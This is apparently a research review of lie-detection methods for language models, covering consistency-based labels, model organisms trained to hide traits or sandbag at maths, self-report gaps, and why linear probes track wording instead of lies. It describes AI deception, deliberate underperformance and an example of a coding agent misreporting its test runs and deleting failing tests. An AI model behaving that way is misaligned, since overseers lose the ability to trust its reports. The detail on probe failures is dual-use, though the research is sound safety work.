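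Imagine a chain of ten people in which the link between the fifth and the sixth is missing. "Can the first person contact the tenth?" is a hard question, and "Can the fourth contact the seventh?" is an easier one about the same gap. The answer to both is no. A model that hasn't noticed the gap should get both wrong. If it says yes to the hard question and no to the easy one in the same conversation, its second answer suggests that it knew about the gap. Wu and colleagues treat the easy answer as the model's belief and the hard one as what it chooses to express. Their deceptive behaviour score is the probability of this combination:

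δ = P(hard question wrong and easy question right)

A second measure, the deceptive intention score, checks whether the errors lean in one direction. It compares equally difficult puzzles whose correct answers are yes and no:

ρ = log[P("yes" when yes is correct) / P("no" when no is correct)]

If a model is right on 90% of the questions with complete chains and 45% of those with broken chains, ρ is log 2, or about 0.69, which suggests a tendency to treat broken chains as complete. A model without this tendency scores about 0, whether it answers everything correctly or guesses.

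A model may also favour the word "yes" regardless of the question. To remove this effect, the researchers ask a logically reversed version of every question, so that the correct answers swap, and take the geometric mean of the two ratios. If the original ratio is 1.8 and the reversed one is 0.8, the corrected ratio is √(1.8 × 0.8) = 1.2. In this example, most of the apparent preference was for the word. The researchers combine the two versions of the behaviour score in the same way.

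Wu and colleagues say that neither score alone establishes deception, since a model that guesses on hard questions and knows the easy answers will have a δ of about 0.5, and a model with a consistent false belief can have a high ρ. They illustrate the patterns with a trivia question about which company developed the first commercial microprocessor. The model answers it three times when asked without added context and three times after the user claims to be a loyal AMD customer.

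| Plain question | With the remark about AMD | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Intel, Intel, Intel | Intel, Intel, Intel | Truthful |
| AMD, AMD, AMD | AMD, AMD, AMD | Consistent mistake |
| Fairchild, Intel, IBM | AMD, Qualcomm, NVIDIA | Guessing |
| Intel, Intel, Intel | AMD, AMD, AMD | Deception |

The answers in the first two rows are equally consistent, so a reader can tell the truthful model from the mistaken one only by knowing that the correct answer is Intel. A model that says in all six trials that it has no feelings could belong in either row. It could also be telling the same lie in every setting, a case the table doesn't include.

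On the puzzles, most of the 16 models tested scored higher on both measures as difficulty increased, and more capable models did not always score lower. The researchers regard high values on both as strong evidence of deception that no prompt requested. That seems too strong, because carelessness with long problems could produce the same result. A model might check short chains carefully but usually answer that long ones are complete without checking. If it answered yes for 95% of long chains, whether or not they were broken, and got every short one right, δ would be 0.95 and ρ would be log(0.95/0.05), or about 2.9, which are both very high.

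The puzzle prompts also contain all the facts, so an easy question can show whether the model has registered the relevant one. Feelings can't be checked this way, because if researchers asked a model whether it minds interruptions or looks forward to anything, its answers would come from the same training as its main denial of feelings. The method is better suited to knowledge and abilities. If a model says it can't decode Base64, researchers can ask it to decode one short word, although that is already a test of behaviour.

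### Agreement with what the model does

Cooney and colleagues used behaviour to check beliefs in 13 model organisms, which are models trained to have a known hidden trait. The traits included assuming that the user is a certain gender and deliberately doing badly at maths in English. For each model, they wrote a system prompt describing the trait and how to deny it, generated about 2,000 questions, and collected replies under that prompt. Another model lightly edited the replies. They then removed the prompt and trained the model on the edited replies.

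The models' private reasoning was not enough to verify their beliefs, because the researchers had trained the models on that reasoning too. A sentence such as "I know the user is female" could be as much a trained response as the denial that follows it. So the researchers wrote new tasks in which the belief would affect the answer without anyone asking about it. One task for the gender models was a translation in which the grammar depends on the speaker's gender.

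On these tasks, the gender models behaved as if the user had the trained gender in 60% of cases when built on Qwen 3.5 27B and 78% when built on Qwen 3.6 27B. The researchers did not expect 100%, because a model can often give a reasonable answer without using the belief. An earlier model from another team, trained to treat the user as female, assumed a male user 23% of the time. On 94% of new maths questions, including some with the maths disguised in words, the maths models reasoned about underperforming.

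This is better evidence than a consistent denial, because the behaviour appeared on tasks outside the training data. But the new tasks covered only the gender and maths models, six of the 13. For the other seven, such as one that invents academic citations, the main evidence of belief is the private reasoning. The 94% figure also counts what the maths models wrote in their reasoning, so it still partly compares a model's words with its other words.

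Comparing statements with behaviour can also wrongly label statements as lies, as with the false confessions of unmodified Llama 3.3 70B. The model made three more false confessions on a further set of 11 questions from Cooney and colleagues, including that its developers had trained it to imitate a weaker model on evaluations. Its rate of false confession ranged from 17.5% to 27% across all their question sets. Gemma 3 27B and two open models from OpenAI made no false confessions on those 11 questions.

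Llama's behaviour doesn't match these confessions, so a consistency rule would label them as lies. It is hard to see why a model would lie to incriminate itself, and a simpler explanation is that Llama tends to agree with such questions. A probe trained on the resulting labels could learn to treat admitting to a hidden goal as a sign of dishonesty.

### Whether models know how they behave

A mismatch between a model's self-description and its behaviour is good evidence of lying only if the model knows how it behaves. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) tested whether models know this, using 12 model configurations and nine behavioural evaluations, including sycophancy, misuse and lying under pressure. For sycophancy, they measured how often a model abandoned a correct answer when the user objected, in each school or university subject, then asked the model to predict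 those rates. The table gives the average correlation between predicted and measured rates across the evaluations.

| Source of the prediction | Correlation |
|---|---|
| The model describing itself, from a summary of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model describing AI agents in general, from the same summary | 0.16 |
| The model describing itself, after seeing the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The model describing AI agents in general, after seeing the exact questions | 0.28 |
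| Other models describing themselves, after seeing the exact questions | 0.35 |
| The measured behaviour of other models | 0.53 |

A model's description of itself matched its behaviour no better than its description of AI agents in general. The other models' reports matched it better than either, although averaging several reports removes some random error, which may explain part of their lead. On some evaluations, nearly all the reliable variation in behaviour was specific to the model, so an accurate self-description could have done better than a general one.

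The errors tended to flatter the models. For harmful behaviours, models gave rates about 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for a generic agent. That could be concealment or a learned way of talking about oneself. Blandfort and Pawar tried a technique from surveys on embarrassing subjects, in which respondents say only how many items on a list apply, not which ones. It recovered nothing where direct questions had failed. This suggests that the models weren't hiding knowledge of their own behaviour, but the technique relies on respondents feeling safer when their answers are deniable, and models may not react that way.

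Other comparisons also found weak links between self-description and behaviour. In *AgentHabit* (2026), 14 models answered 23 multiple-choice questions about their usual behaviour, such as how they respond when a user's requirements can't all be met. Their answers matched their most common behaviour 50.9% of the time, compared with 33.3% for random choice. *The Personality Illusion* (2025) tested whether self-reported personality traits predict behaviour in the direction expected from research on people. For smaller Llama and Qwen models, the link was in the expected direction 43% to 50% of the time, no better than chance.

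Some self-reports are inversely related to behaviour. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) asked models to rate statements about their preferences, then placed the models in situations where those preferences would matter. For several traits, higher ratings generally went with less of the corresponding behaviour. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) compared self-descriptions with human ratings for nine models. The two were unrelated or inversely related on every factor except verbosity. All 25 models in that study rejected a description of themselves as deferential, which looks more like a shared effect of training than 25 separate observations.

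Part of the gap may come from the questionnaires, since broad traits poorly predict behaviour on a particular task, even in people. Even so, labelling every mismatch a lie would put many honest mistakes in the lie class.

A model may be even less able to report why it gave an answer. In another setting from Hopkins and colleagues, a few worked examples teach the model that a star marks the correct option. When a later question has the star beside a wrong option, the model chooses that option and explains its choice in terms of the question's subject matter, without mentioning the star. The dataset labels this explanation a lie. But the researchers suggest that the process that writes the explanation may have no information about what determined the choice. If so, the model is making up a plausible reason rather than hiding the real one, and its activations may contain no contrary belief from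 which a probe could learn to detect a lie.

### What wrong labels do to test scores

Even moderate error rates can make a consistency-labelled test misleading, because honest answers usually outnumber lies. Suppose 1,000 replies contain 100 lies, and the consistency rule labels 60% of the lies and 10% of the honest answers as lies. The "lie" class then contains 60 lies and 90 honest answers, so only 40% of its replies are lies.

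A perfect detector would flag those 60 and correctly pass the other 90, so its measured detection rate would be 40%. It would also flag the 40 real lies that the rule missed, and these would count as false alarms, at a rate of 40/850 or 4.7%. The table compares the perfect detector with one that has only learned the labelling rule, perhaps by recognising the kind of reply in which answers tend to change.

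| Detector | Reported detection | Reported false alarms | True detection | True false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 40% | 4.7% | 100% | 0% |
| Copies the labelling rule | 100% | 0% | 60% | 10% |

The test ranks the worse detector first, and more test data with the same labelling rule would only make the wrong ranking look more certain. Hopkins and colleagues suspect that something similar happened in their study, where detectors did well on the kinds of lie they were trained on and much worse on others. They suggest that a sycophancy detector may have learned only to recognise agreement.

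In general, if a share π of replies are lies, and the rule marks a share s of the lies and f of the honest answers, the share of real lies in the "lie" class is

p = πs / [πs + (1 − π)f]

With π and f both at 10%, raising s from 60% to 90% improves p only from 40% to 50%. Keeping s at 60% and lowering f to 2% improves p to 77%. A reviewer with limited time should therefore look for honest answers in the "lie" class before searching for lies that the rule missed.

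The result also depends heavily on how common lies are. With the same rule, p is 86% if half the replies are lies and 6% if one in a hundred is. Strong pressure produces many lies, so researchers who apply it may get fairly good labels. If they used the same rule on everyday conversations, where lies are presumably rare, almost all the replies labelled as lies would be honest.

AUROC suffers too. Let q be the share of real lies in the "honest" class, and suppose that the labelling errors are unrelated to the detector's scores. A detector with a true AUROC of A will then appear to have

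0.5 + (p − q)(A − 0.5)

In the example, p is 0.40 and q is 0.047, so the perfect detector gets an AUROC of 0.68 instead of 1.0, and one with a true AUROC of 0.9 gets 0.64. The difference between the two detectors shrinks from 0.1 to about 0.04, which a small test set might not reveal.

Researchers can estimate s and f for checkable statements by labelling a sample with a more accurate method. No such method exists for uncheckable self-statements, so both rates are unknown and researchers can't correct the scores.

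### When behaviour is the only outside evidence

The case for still using behaviour is that researchers have no other evidence to rely on for many self-statements. A model's other answers come from the same training as the statement in question, and methods that read beliefs directly from activations need validation of their own. Smith and colleagues also adopt a view of belief on which talk of beliefs gets its meaning from behaviour. They consider actions that contradict a speaker's claimed beliefs to be the most convincing evidence of deceit.

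A chatbot offers little behaviour to compare with its statements because nearly everything it does is write text. When two of its statements conflict, the conflict doesn't show which one it believes. Agents that run programs or use other software offer more behaviour to check. Suppose a coding agent reports that it ran every test, but the log shows that it ran two of twenty. The log is independent of the report, and if it was in the agent's context when the agent wrote the report, the false claim is unlikely to come from ignorance, though it could come from carelessness.

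Inferring a belief from an action also requires some idea of what the agent wants. We can learn what a dog believes about an unattended sandwich because we know it wants food. Smith and colleagues point out that a language model's goals are often as uncertain as its beliefs. If an agent says it only wants to help and then deletes a user's failing tests, it may be working against the user, or it may have concluded that the user wanted a clean report.

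Some uses of a probe don't require knowing what the model believes. For the modest auditing use that Cooney and colleagues describe, it may be enough to show that a model carries out the harmful behaviour and that the detector helps to catch it. If an auditor finds that a model consistently favours applicants of one nationality while saying it has no preference, the auditor has learned something important, even if the model is unaware of its bias. The accurate label for the model's statement is "contradicted by behaviour". If dataset builders keep this label separate from "lie", they can still train a probe on such statements, and the probe's users will know what an alarm means.

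Labelling by consistency only works for statements that rule something out. "I cannot decode this text" rules out decoding it, and "I only want to help" at least rules out sabotage. It is unclear what "I have no feelings" rules out. A researcher could decide that a model with feelings would leave abusive conversations when given the chance, and then test for that. But a model could leave because it learned to from stories about people who do, or because its developer trained it to, so the behaviour would be no easier to interpret than the statement.

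If no behaviour could contradict a statement, a consistency rule will never mark it as a lie, so an automated pipeline will label it honest. A dataset builder can find such statements by writing down the test first, as for the third label, and can then leave them without a consistency label.

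## What probes detect when the truth of a self-statement is known

"I do not know the answer" and "I have no feelings" are both first-person denials that models learned as stock phrases. But researchers can check whether a denial of knowledge is true, so they can find out whether a probe is responding to the lie or only to the phrase.

The basic check is to ask the model a question and, in a separate prompt, ask only whether it knows the answer. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) does this, and its second prompt also tells the model to say "No" if it is uncertain, so "No" is the honest reply when the model would only be guessing. A guess at a four-option question is right a quarter of the time, so one correct answer doesn't prove that a denial was a lie. *Telling FIBS* (2026), a study of probes for sabotage and deception, uses a stricter test for exam questions, keeping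 a question only if the model picks the same letter in all ten neutral attempts.

### A dataset where the wording gives the label away

One part of Liars' Bench consists almost entirely of models' claims about what they know. Each prompt contains a four-option question about hazardous science and tells the model to say whether it knows the answer, "and nothing else". As Moustafa, Feser and Mai explain in *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026), a reply counts as a lie if the model denies knowing the answer even though researchers have established that it believes the correct one.

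For Llama 3.3 70B, the dataset has 139 lies and 2,000 honest answers. Al Zami and colleagues counted the denials of knowledge and found 125 among the lies but only 135 among the honest answers. Someone could therefore call every denial a lie, without looking at any activations, and do very well. For a yes-or-no rule like this,

AUROC = ½(1 + detection rate − false-alarm rate) = ½(1 + 125/139 − 135/2000) = 0.916

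The benchmark's standard probe, trained on instruction pairs using layer 20 activations, scored 0.12 on the same replies. Since nearly all the lies are denials and few of the honest answers are, this low score suggests that the probe rates denials as honest. Moustafa and colleagues got similar results with Mistral Small 3.1, where their logistic-regression probes scored 0.14 and 0.13 at two depths. A probe trained on half of the dataset and tested on the other half reached 0.94 and 0.95, so the activations do separate the two classes, though that probe could also have used differences in wording.

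Al Zami and colleagues also trained a probe with the standard recipe at layer 40 of Llama, and its AUROC was 0.936. Going by AUROC alone, a researcher would conclude that the method fails at layer 20 and works at layer 40. But neither AUROC shows whether the probe can tell a false denial from a true one.

### Comparing identical sentences

To find that out, Al Zami and colleagues kept only the replies that read exactly "I do not know the answer." On Llama this left 78 lies and 112 honest denials. A rule based on wording scores 0.5 here. A probe can do better because a token's activations also depend on the text before it, so the same sentence produces different activations after different questions.

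An AUROC above 0.5 is not enough to show that a probe detects lies. The researchers scored the same 190 replies with 1,000 random directions, and the middle 95% of the resulting AUROCs extended up to 0.733. A probe that scores below 0.733 does no better than many random directions.

The average score over random directions is uninformative. It stays near 0.5 because every direction has an opposite that scores equally far on the other side of 0.5. The useful measure is the spread of scores, which varies between tests. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), where probes had to distinguish evaluation prompts from ordinary user conversations, random directions scored close to 0.5 at every layer of six models.

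The much wider spread on the identical denials is not just a result of small numbers. If a direction's scores had nothing to do with the labels, sampling error would keep 95% of AUROCs within about

1.96 × √[(n + m + 1) / (12nm)]

of 0.5, where n is the number of lies and m the number of honest replies. That puts the upper limit at 0.58 for Llama. For Mistral, which has 494 lies and 729 honest denials with identical wording, it is 0.53, but the random range on those replies reached 0.755. The two groups must therefore differ along many directions, presumably because they follow different questions.

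On Llama's full set of 2,139 replies, the range of scores for random directions reached 0.926. Some random directions therefore ranked the lies better than the rule based on wording did, and comparing a new probe only with 0.5 would have badly misled a researcher.

### Role-play directions follow the phrase

One proposed remedy for unreliable probes uses directions from role-play. In *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?*, Mahadik and Skapars (2026) had two small Llama models play eight deceptive roles, such as a spin doctor, and seven honest ones, such as a whistleblower. They got a direction by subtracting the average activations of the honest roles from those of the deceptive ones. This method needs no labelled lies, and the direction worked better than chance on several deception datasets, though these did not include denials of knowledge.

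Al Zami and colleagues rebuilt this direction for larger models and call it the published contrast. Its deceptive roles mislead by controlling what they disclose, but none feigns ignorance, so the researchers wrote ten more roles. Four know the answer but deny knowing it, three are sincerely ignorant, and three know the answer and give it. The knowledge-denial contrast uses only these ten roles, and the extended contrast combines them with the published ones.

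On Llama's full dataset, the new roles separated lies from honest answers well overall, but the knowledge-denial contrast also flagged nearly all the honest denials. At the middle layer, the AUROC was 0.593 for the published contrast, 0.919 for the knowledge-denial contrast and 0.912 for the extended contrast. With the threshold set on ordinary answers, the knowledge-denial contrast flagged 88% of the lies, 95% of the honest denials and none of the honest claims to know the answer. Its balanced accuracy was still 0.910 because honest denials make up less than 7% of the honest answers.

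The table shows the AUROCs for identically worded replies at each model's middle layer. The last column gives the upper end of the random range.

| Model | Lies / honest | Published contrast | Knowledge-denial contrast | Extended contrast | Random range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 78 / 112 | 0.715 | 0.712 | 0.721 | 0.733 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 435 / 128 | 0.504 | 0.550 | 0.518 | 0.584 |
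| Gemma 3 27B | 34 / 85 | 0.484 | 0.530 | 0.624 | 0.622 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 24B | 494 / 729 | 0.784 | 0.647 | 0.760 | 0.755 |

All three contrasts stay within the random range on Llama and Qwen. On Gemma, two do and the extended contrast is at the edge, but 34 lies are too few to support a conclusion, and the replies share only their opening sentence. On Mistral, the published contrast clearly exceeds the range, even though none of its roles pretends not to know something. The knowledge-denial contrast, which has such roles, stays well within it.

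A later experiment on Llama supports the view that these directions mostly follow wording. The researchers increased the number of role-play questions from 30 to 150, and the extended contrast's AUROC on the full dataset fell by 0.134. Most of the fall came from questions that an honest role truthfully answers with "I don't know". With those questions in the training data, the phrase no longer appears mainly in the deceptive roles' answers. The better-balanced direction therefore looked much worse on the full dataset, but its score on the identical sentences rose slightly, from 0.721 to 0.739, which is still at the edge of the random range.

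### A direction built from known and unknowable questions

If a model denies knowing something, the denial is false when the model does know it. Al Zami and colleagues therefore looked for a direction that separates known from unknown answers, which requires no examples of lying. Claude Opus wrote 60 general questions that a large model can certainly answer, and 60 that nobody can answer because they concern private, unrecorded details of real places. The researchers put all 120 into the benchmark's template. They then wrote the replies themselves, following every question with each of two denials. One was "I do not know the answer", and the other was slightly longer. The knowledge direction is

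average activations after known questions − average activations after unknowable questions

The same two sentences appear equally often in both averages, so the wording of the reply does not affect the difference. A higher score means the activations are more similar to those of a false denial.

This table gives the AUROCs on the same set of identically worded replies, along with those of the probe trained on instruction pairs at the same layer.

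| Model | Knowledge direction | Instruction-pair probe | Random range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.793 | 0.779 | 0.733 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 24B | 0.840 | 0.766 | 0.755 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.602 | 0.543 | 0.584 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.585 | 0.481 | 0.622 |

The direction works on Llama and Mistral, barely works on Qwen, and fails on Gemma's small sample. The evidence is strongest on Mistral, where it exceeded the random range at all 16 depths tested and clearly beat the instruction-pair probe. On Llama it did not beat that probe by more than the margin of error, and the low end of its 95% interval (0.728 to 0.852) is just below the top of the random range. However, the researchers also built 1,000 directions on Llama after shuffling the 120 questions so that each side had equal numbers of known and unknowable ones. None scored as high as the original direction, so the result depends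 on the contrast between the two kinds of question.

A direction can also score well on the full dataset by responding to wording, even if wording played no part in building it. The knowledge direction had an AUROC of 0.865 on all of Llama's replies. Removing the part of it that responds to the words of a denial lowered this to 0.349. On the identical sentences, the same removal barely changed the AUROC (0.793 to 0.792). Only the result on identical sentences is good evidence that the direction detects anything besides wording.

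The direction is also not ready for use as an alarm. On Llama, it caught an average of 21% of the lies across five kinds of lie, with the cutoff for each kind set to flag 1% of the honest answers. On Gemma, it tended to score lies told under instruction lower than honest answers, with an AUROC of 0.277. On models trained to keep a secret, it had a narrow success with Llama and failed with Mistral.

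### What else could separate the two groups

The lies and the honest denials come from different questions. The questions the model can answer are probably easier, more widely discussed or concentrated in certain fields, and a direction could pick up any of these differences. The questions used to build the knowledge direction have the same problem. A text classifier without access to the model could tell the known questions from the unknowable ones 95% of the time. Al Zami and colleagues built a new direction from matched pairs of questions, which lowered that figure to 86%, and the new direction scored 0.796 on Llama. This replication adds only limited evidence, because the two directions are almost parallel and the researchers tested them on the same replies.

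Alternatively, the direction may track whether a question has an answer at all. *Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions* (2025) looks for a direction that separates questions a given passage answers from those it doesn't. Answerability in this sense depends on the text, not on what the model knows. It can't fully explain the results here, since every question in the benchmark has an answer among its four options. A graded version, such as how obscure the question is, could explain them.

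Comparing two models with different gaps in their knowledge could help to separate these explanations. A researcher could collect questions that Llama can answer and Mistral can't, and vice versa. If Llama's direction tracks Llama's own knowledge, it should match which of these questions Llama can answer, rather than which Mistral can. If it tracks the difficulty or subject of a question, there is no reason to expect it to match one model better than the other.

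*Telling FIBS* avoids the problem by keeping the question fixed. It gives a model a hint towards an answer the model doesn't believe, then samples up to 16 replies to the same prompt. The model keeps its own answer in some replies and switches in others, which yields pairs for 197 to 601 questions per model. The probe reads a follow-up question, "Would you have given the same answer without outside help?", with the reply already filled in. Subject and difficulty are the same within each pair, so they can't reveal the label, but the answer the model chose still differs.

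The prompt also needs to be controlled. Jayabahu inserted replies that never state the secret bit after honest and deceptive instructions, so none of them was a lie. Probes still separated the two instructions, with AUROCs of 0.66 to 0.95 on games and wordings they had not been trained on. When von Klinski and colleagues placed true and false answers under the same character prompt, one instruction-pair probe fell from 0.862 to 0.438 on Llama. A probe trained on pairs of true and false replies to the same prompt hardly changed, going from 0.906 to 0.901, apparently because the prompt was held fixed during training.

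Even with every confounder removed, the knowledge direction would detect false denials, which may not all be lies. A model trained to avoid hazardous subjects might say "I do not know" as a conditioned response, and the direction would score that reply the same as a deliberate lie. A small steering experiment by Al Zami and colleagues raises a similar doubt. Subtracting the direction from Llama's activations raised its rate of denial on benchmark questions from 5% to 70%, though Llama still gave the answers when asked for them. Random directions raised the rate by at most 10 points. The denials were false, but the steering may have removed the signal the model uses to judge whether it knows something, in which case the model may have been sincerely wrong about itself. The researchers call the experiment only suggestive.

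### Checkable denials as a control group

A dataset builder deciding how to treat "I have no feelings" can first try each treatment on denials of knowledge, whose truth can be checked. The builder withholds the true labels, treats the denials as if nobody could check them, trains the probe, and then uses the labels to see what went wrong. The test set should contain both true and false denials, all with the same wording, in response to questions that were not used in training.

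| Treatment | What to do with the training denials | What to measure on the test denials |
|---|---|---|
| Honest-or-lie label | Label them all honest, then repeat with all labelled lies | Loss of AUROC compared with a probe trained on the true labels |
| Leaving them out | Remove them all | AUROC, and the share of true and of false denials that the probe flags |
| Third label | Put them all in the third class | Share of false denials that end up in the third class |
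| Consistency label | Apply the rule | Share of true and of false denials that the rule marks as lies |

Llama told 78 lies and gave 112 honest denials, so labelling every example honest would mislabel 41% of them, and labelling every example a lie would mislabel 59%. A builder could directly measure the harm done by these wrong labels. The trial also provides the consistency rule's two error rates, which are needed to correct a test score.

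The trial should include a probe trained with the true labels, because a poor score could otherwise mean that no probe of that type can separate the denials. It should also include random directions, scored on the same test replies. The trial also needs enough replies to detect small differences. When Al Zami and colleagues compared two detectors on Llama's 190 identical sentences, the 95% interval for the difference in AUROC extended about 0.03 in each direction, so a trial of that size would probably miss a treatment that lowered the AUROC by 0.02.

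Some of these controls also belong in the final training data, so that "I do not know the answer" is equally common in both classes. The experiment with 150 role-play questions suggests that this balance matters and that the score on an unbalanced test is likely to fall.

### Why success on knowledge does not carry over to feelings

Many probes fail to separate true from false denials of knowledge. A probe that succeeds could still be wrong about "I have no feelings", because the signal it uses may be specific to knowledge.

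The knowledge direction shows how this could happen. It gives a high score when the activations resemble those that follow a question the model can answer. If the model says "I do not know", a high score is a reason to suspect a lie. But training has also given the model a firm answer to "Do you have feelings?", so the activations after that question may resemble those for a question it can answer. The reply "I have no feelings" would then get a high score even if it were sincere, because knowing the answer to a question doesn't conflict with giving it.

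Researchers also can't build an equivalent "feelings direction" by the same method. They would need one set of cases in which the model has a feeling and denies it, and another in which it has no feeling and gives the same denial. They can fill both sets for knowledge by choosing the questions, but with feelings they don't know which cases belong in which set. Choosing prompts that seem emotional would only produce a direction for emotional prompts.

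A more general lie detector might avoid this difficulty if all lies shared some internal signal. A shared signal would be more plausible if the probe passed tests on knowledge, identity and ability, especially after training on only one of them. But in all these tests, the model has some state that researchers can establish and that its words contradict. When a model denies having feelings, there may be no such state, and then the probe's score could be neither right nor wrong.

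Failure on the control group is easier to generalize than success. If a probe gives the same scores to true and false versions of "I do not know the answer", it can't detect when a familiar denial is false. Its low score on "I have no feelings" is then no evidence that the model is sincere.

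## What the detectors report on deception nobody staged

Nobody has a labelled collection of lies that models told without being prompted or trained to. Researchers can only estimate how a detector would do on natural deception by testing it on lies they instructed or trained a model to tell. A detector that loses accuracy between instructed and trained lies may well lose accuracy on natural deception too, but nobody can say how much.

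### From prompted lies to trained ones

Cooney and colleagues ran this comparison with three detectors that do not read the model's private reasoning. The table gives median scores on prompted lies about trivia and on lies from models the researchers trained to hide something.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted | Balanced accuracy, trained | AUROC, prompted | AUROC, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
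| Probe trained on instruction pairs | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Probe that reads the answer to "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Classifier of answers to 50 unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

The instruction-pair probe could still rank lies above honest answers to some extent, but its balanced accuracy fell almost to chance, so the cutoff was in the wrong place. If 1% of the honest answers in this test exceeded the cutoff, as ordinary replies did, a balanced accuracy of 0.52 would mean that the probe caught 5% of the lies. The best of the three, at 0.65, would have caught 31%.

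The judge model that reads the private reasoning reached 0.82 on the trained models, though the researchers had kept only transcripts whose reasoning revealed the hidden belief. The judge also depends on that reasoning, and it scored between 0.52 and 0.60, well below both probes, on prompted lies from four models that write none.

The two tests differ in subject as well as training. The prompted lies are about trivia, while the trained models lie about themselves. For the models that deny knowing the user's gender, the lies are compared with honest answers about whether they know the user's age or hair colour, so the two can sound much alike.

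To separate the two effects, Cooney and colleagues gave an untrained Qwen 3.5 27B a system prompt describing the gender secret. The instruction-pair probe had a balanced accuracy of 0.50 and the unrelated-questions classifier 0.51, so both failed on this self-statement even without training. The "did you lie?" probe scored 0.85, which suggests that training caused its later drop. This test covers only one secret and one model, but it shows that good results on prompted lies about trivia are weak evidence that a probe will work on self-statements.

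Trained lying is also only a stand-in for natural deception. Cooney and colleagues taught models to lie using replies written under a system prompt, so the trained lying may still resemble prompted lying. They point out that natural lying could emerge at any stage of training and look different internally. They did not train any model to evade the detectors. All four detectors did better on more capable models, but the researchers measured this only on prompted lies.

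Detectors can also do worse on kinds of lie they weren't trained on. Hopkins and colleagues used whole language models rather than probes, fine-tuning Gemma 3 models to answer whether a transcript contained a lie. Their AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on the kinds of lie they were trained on, but reached only 0.70 to 0.75 on others. Combining more datasets didn't close the gap, and most of the improvement came within the first 400 examples.

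Where detectors did transfer between settings, their success seemed to depend on surface similarity. A detector trained on one kind of claimed inability worked in the chess setting, where the model also pretends to be less able than it is, but training on factual lies did not help with role-play. Hopkins and colleagues did not test deception in actual use, and they expect detectors that fail in their controlled settings to fail on harder cases too.

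Wang, Treutlein and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques*, came closer to natural deception. They asked the publicly released model Claude Sonnet 3.7 multiple-choice questions, once in neutral wording and once with a hint that the user meant harm. The model often answered correctly with the neutral wording and incorrectly with the hint, although they had neither instructed nor trained it to give wrong answers. But they selected the questions for this pattern, and they started each reply with an open parenthesis because the model otherwise often refused.

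### Falsehoods told in character

A model can also say false things because it has taken on a character. von Klinski and colleagues gave three models 15 personas whose beliefs contradict established facts, including an astrologer, a Party member from *1984* and a phlogiston chemist. They asked each persona about 100 yes-or-no questions. The system prompts described the character without telling the model how to answer, and the first author checked the replies by hand. The dataset contains 8,916 replies.

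The researchers then tested eight earlier probes, one of them in two versions. The probes differ mainly in their training data, so the results are largely a comparison of datasets. The table gives AUROCs for Llama 3.3 70B. In the first column of scores, the true answers follow an ordinary assistant prompt and the false answers follow a persona prompt. In the second, both follow the persona prompt.

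The last two columns are tests for shortcuts. In the likelihood test, worked examples reward wrong answers, which makes a false answer more probable than a true one. The belief test describes a character who privately believes something false, such as 7 × 6 = 13, but doesn't tell the model to state that belief.

| Training data | Separate prompts | Same prompt | Likelihood | Character's belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
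| True and false statements, outside a conversation | 0.628 | 0.607 | 0.982 | 0.621 |
| The same statements as assistant replies | 0.899 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 |
| Instruction pairs ("honest" or "dishonest") | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.747 |
| Instruction pairs ("honest" or "untruthful") | 0.921 | 0.824 | 0.588 | 1.000 |
| Characters with a reason to deceive | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.720 | 0.640 |
| Answers to "did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 |
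| True and false replies to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.639 | 1.000 |
| "Are you a helpful AI?" | 0.549 | 0.325 | 0.791 | 1.000 |
| "Are you being deceptive?" | 0.196 | 0.655 | 0.643 | 0.000 |
| New probe, with instructions to answer falsely | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Among the earlier probes that did well with separate prompts, the two that held up best under a shared prompt were trained on contrasting replies rather than contrasting instructions, though one probe trained on instruction pairs still scored 0.824. The "did you lie?" probe fell the most, from 0.901 to 0.328. Perhaps a model playing a flat-earther treats "the Earth is round" as the lie when it is asked the follow-up question.

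On Gemma 4 31B, the "did you lie?" probe was nearly perfect on all three of the study's shortcut tests, including the one with square brackets, but scored 0.171 under a shared persona prompt. Von Klinski and colleagues infer that there are other shortcuts not yet found.

They used single questions and explicit persona prompts, whereas models in real use tend to drift into other characters over long conversations. This drift is a problem for self-statements if the dataset labels replies by the ordinary assistant's beliefs. When a character says it feels lonely, the claim would be labeled a lie because it contradicts the assistant's usual denial of feelings. A probe trained on these labels would learn to treat that trained denial as the truth.

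The research group EleutherAI saw similar reversals while competing in a lie-detection contest in July 2026. It trained more than ten linear probes, which usually showed promising results on the development data but then scored near or below chance on a new set. Afterwards, it ran five probes on a collection of deception datasets, and each probe rated honest answers as more deceptive than lies on at least one dataset. EleutherAI reports that these reversals were statistically significant. Its final entry used a single probe, and only for transcripts that involved tools and contained no claim its judge could check.

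### Matching the probe to the kind of deception

If no single probe works everywhere, a developer could build one for each kind of deception. Natarajan and colleagues wrote instruction pairs for 16 types, such as bluffing, concealment and partial truth, and tested the resulting probes on ten deception datasets with Gemma 2 9B. The standard probe had an average AUROC of 0.689. The best single alternative, chosen on separate examples, reached 0.721, and picking the best specialised probe for each dataset gave 0.797.

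The last figure is an upper bound, because the researchers chose the probes after seeing their test results. A fairer check used synthetic data in which the type of deception was known beforehand. The probe matched to the deception type beat the standard one for 12 of the 16 types, but it was among the top three for only eight. Some gains were large but still left the probe unreliable. On a dataset of lies told under pressure, the AUROC rose from 0.374 to 0.697.

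A specialised probe can also avoid some false alarms. In one example, a model playing a Boeing spokesperson truthfully answers an airline executive's question about known faults in an aircraft. The standard probe flagged the answer, perhaps because the role called for a lie, but a probe trained on "overt lie" instructions did not.

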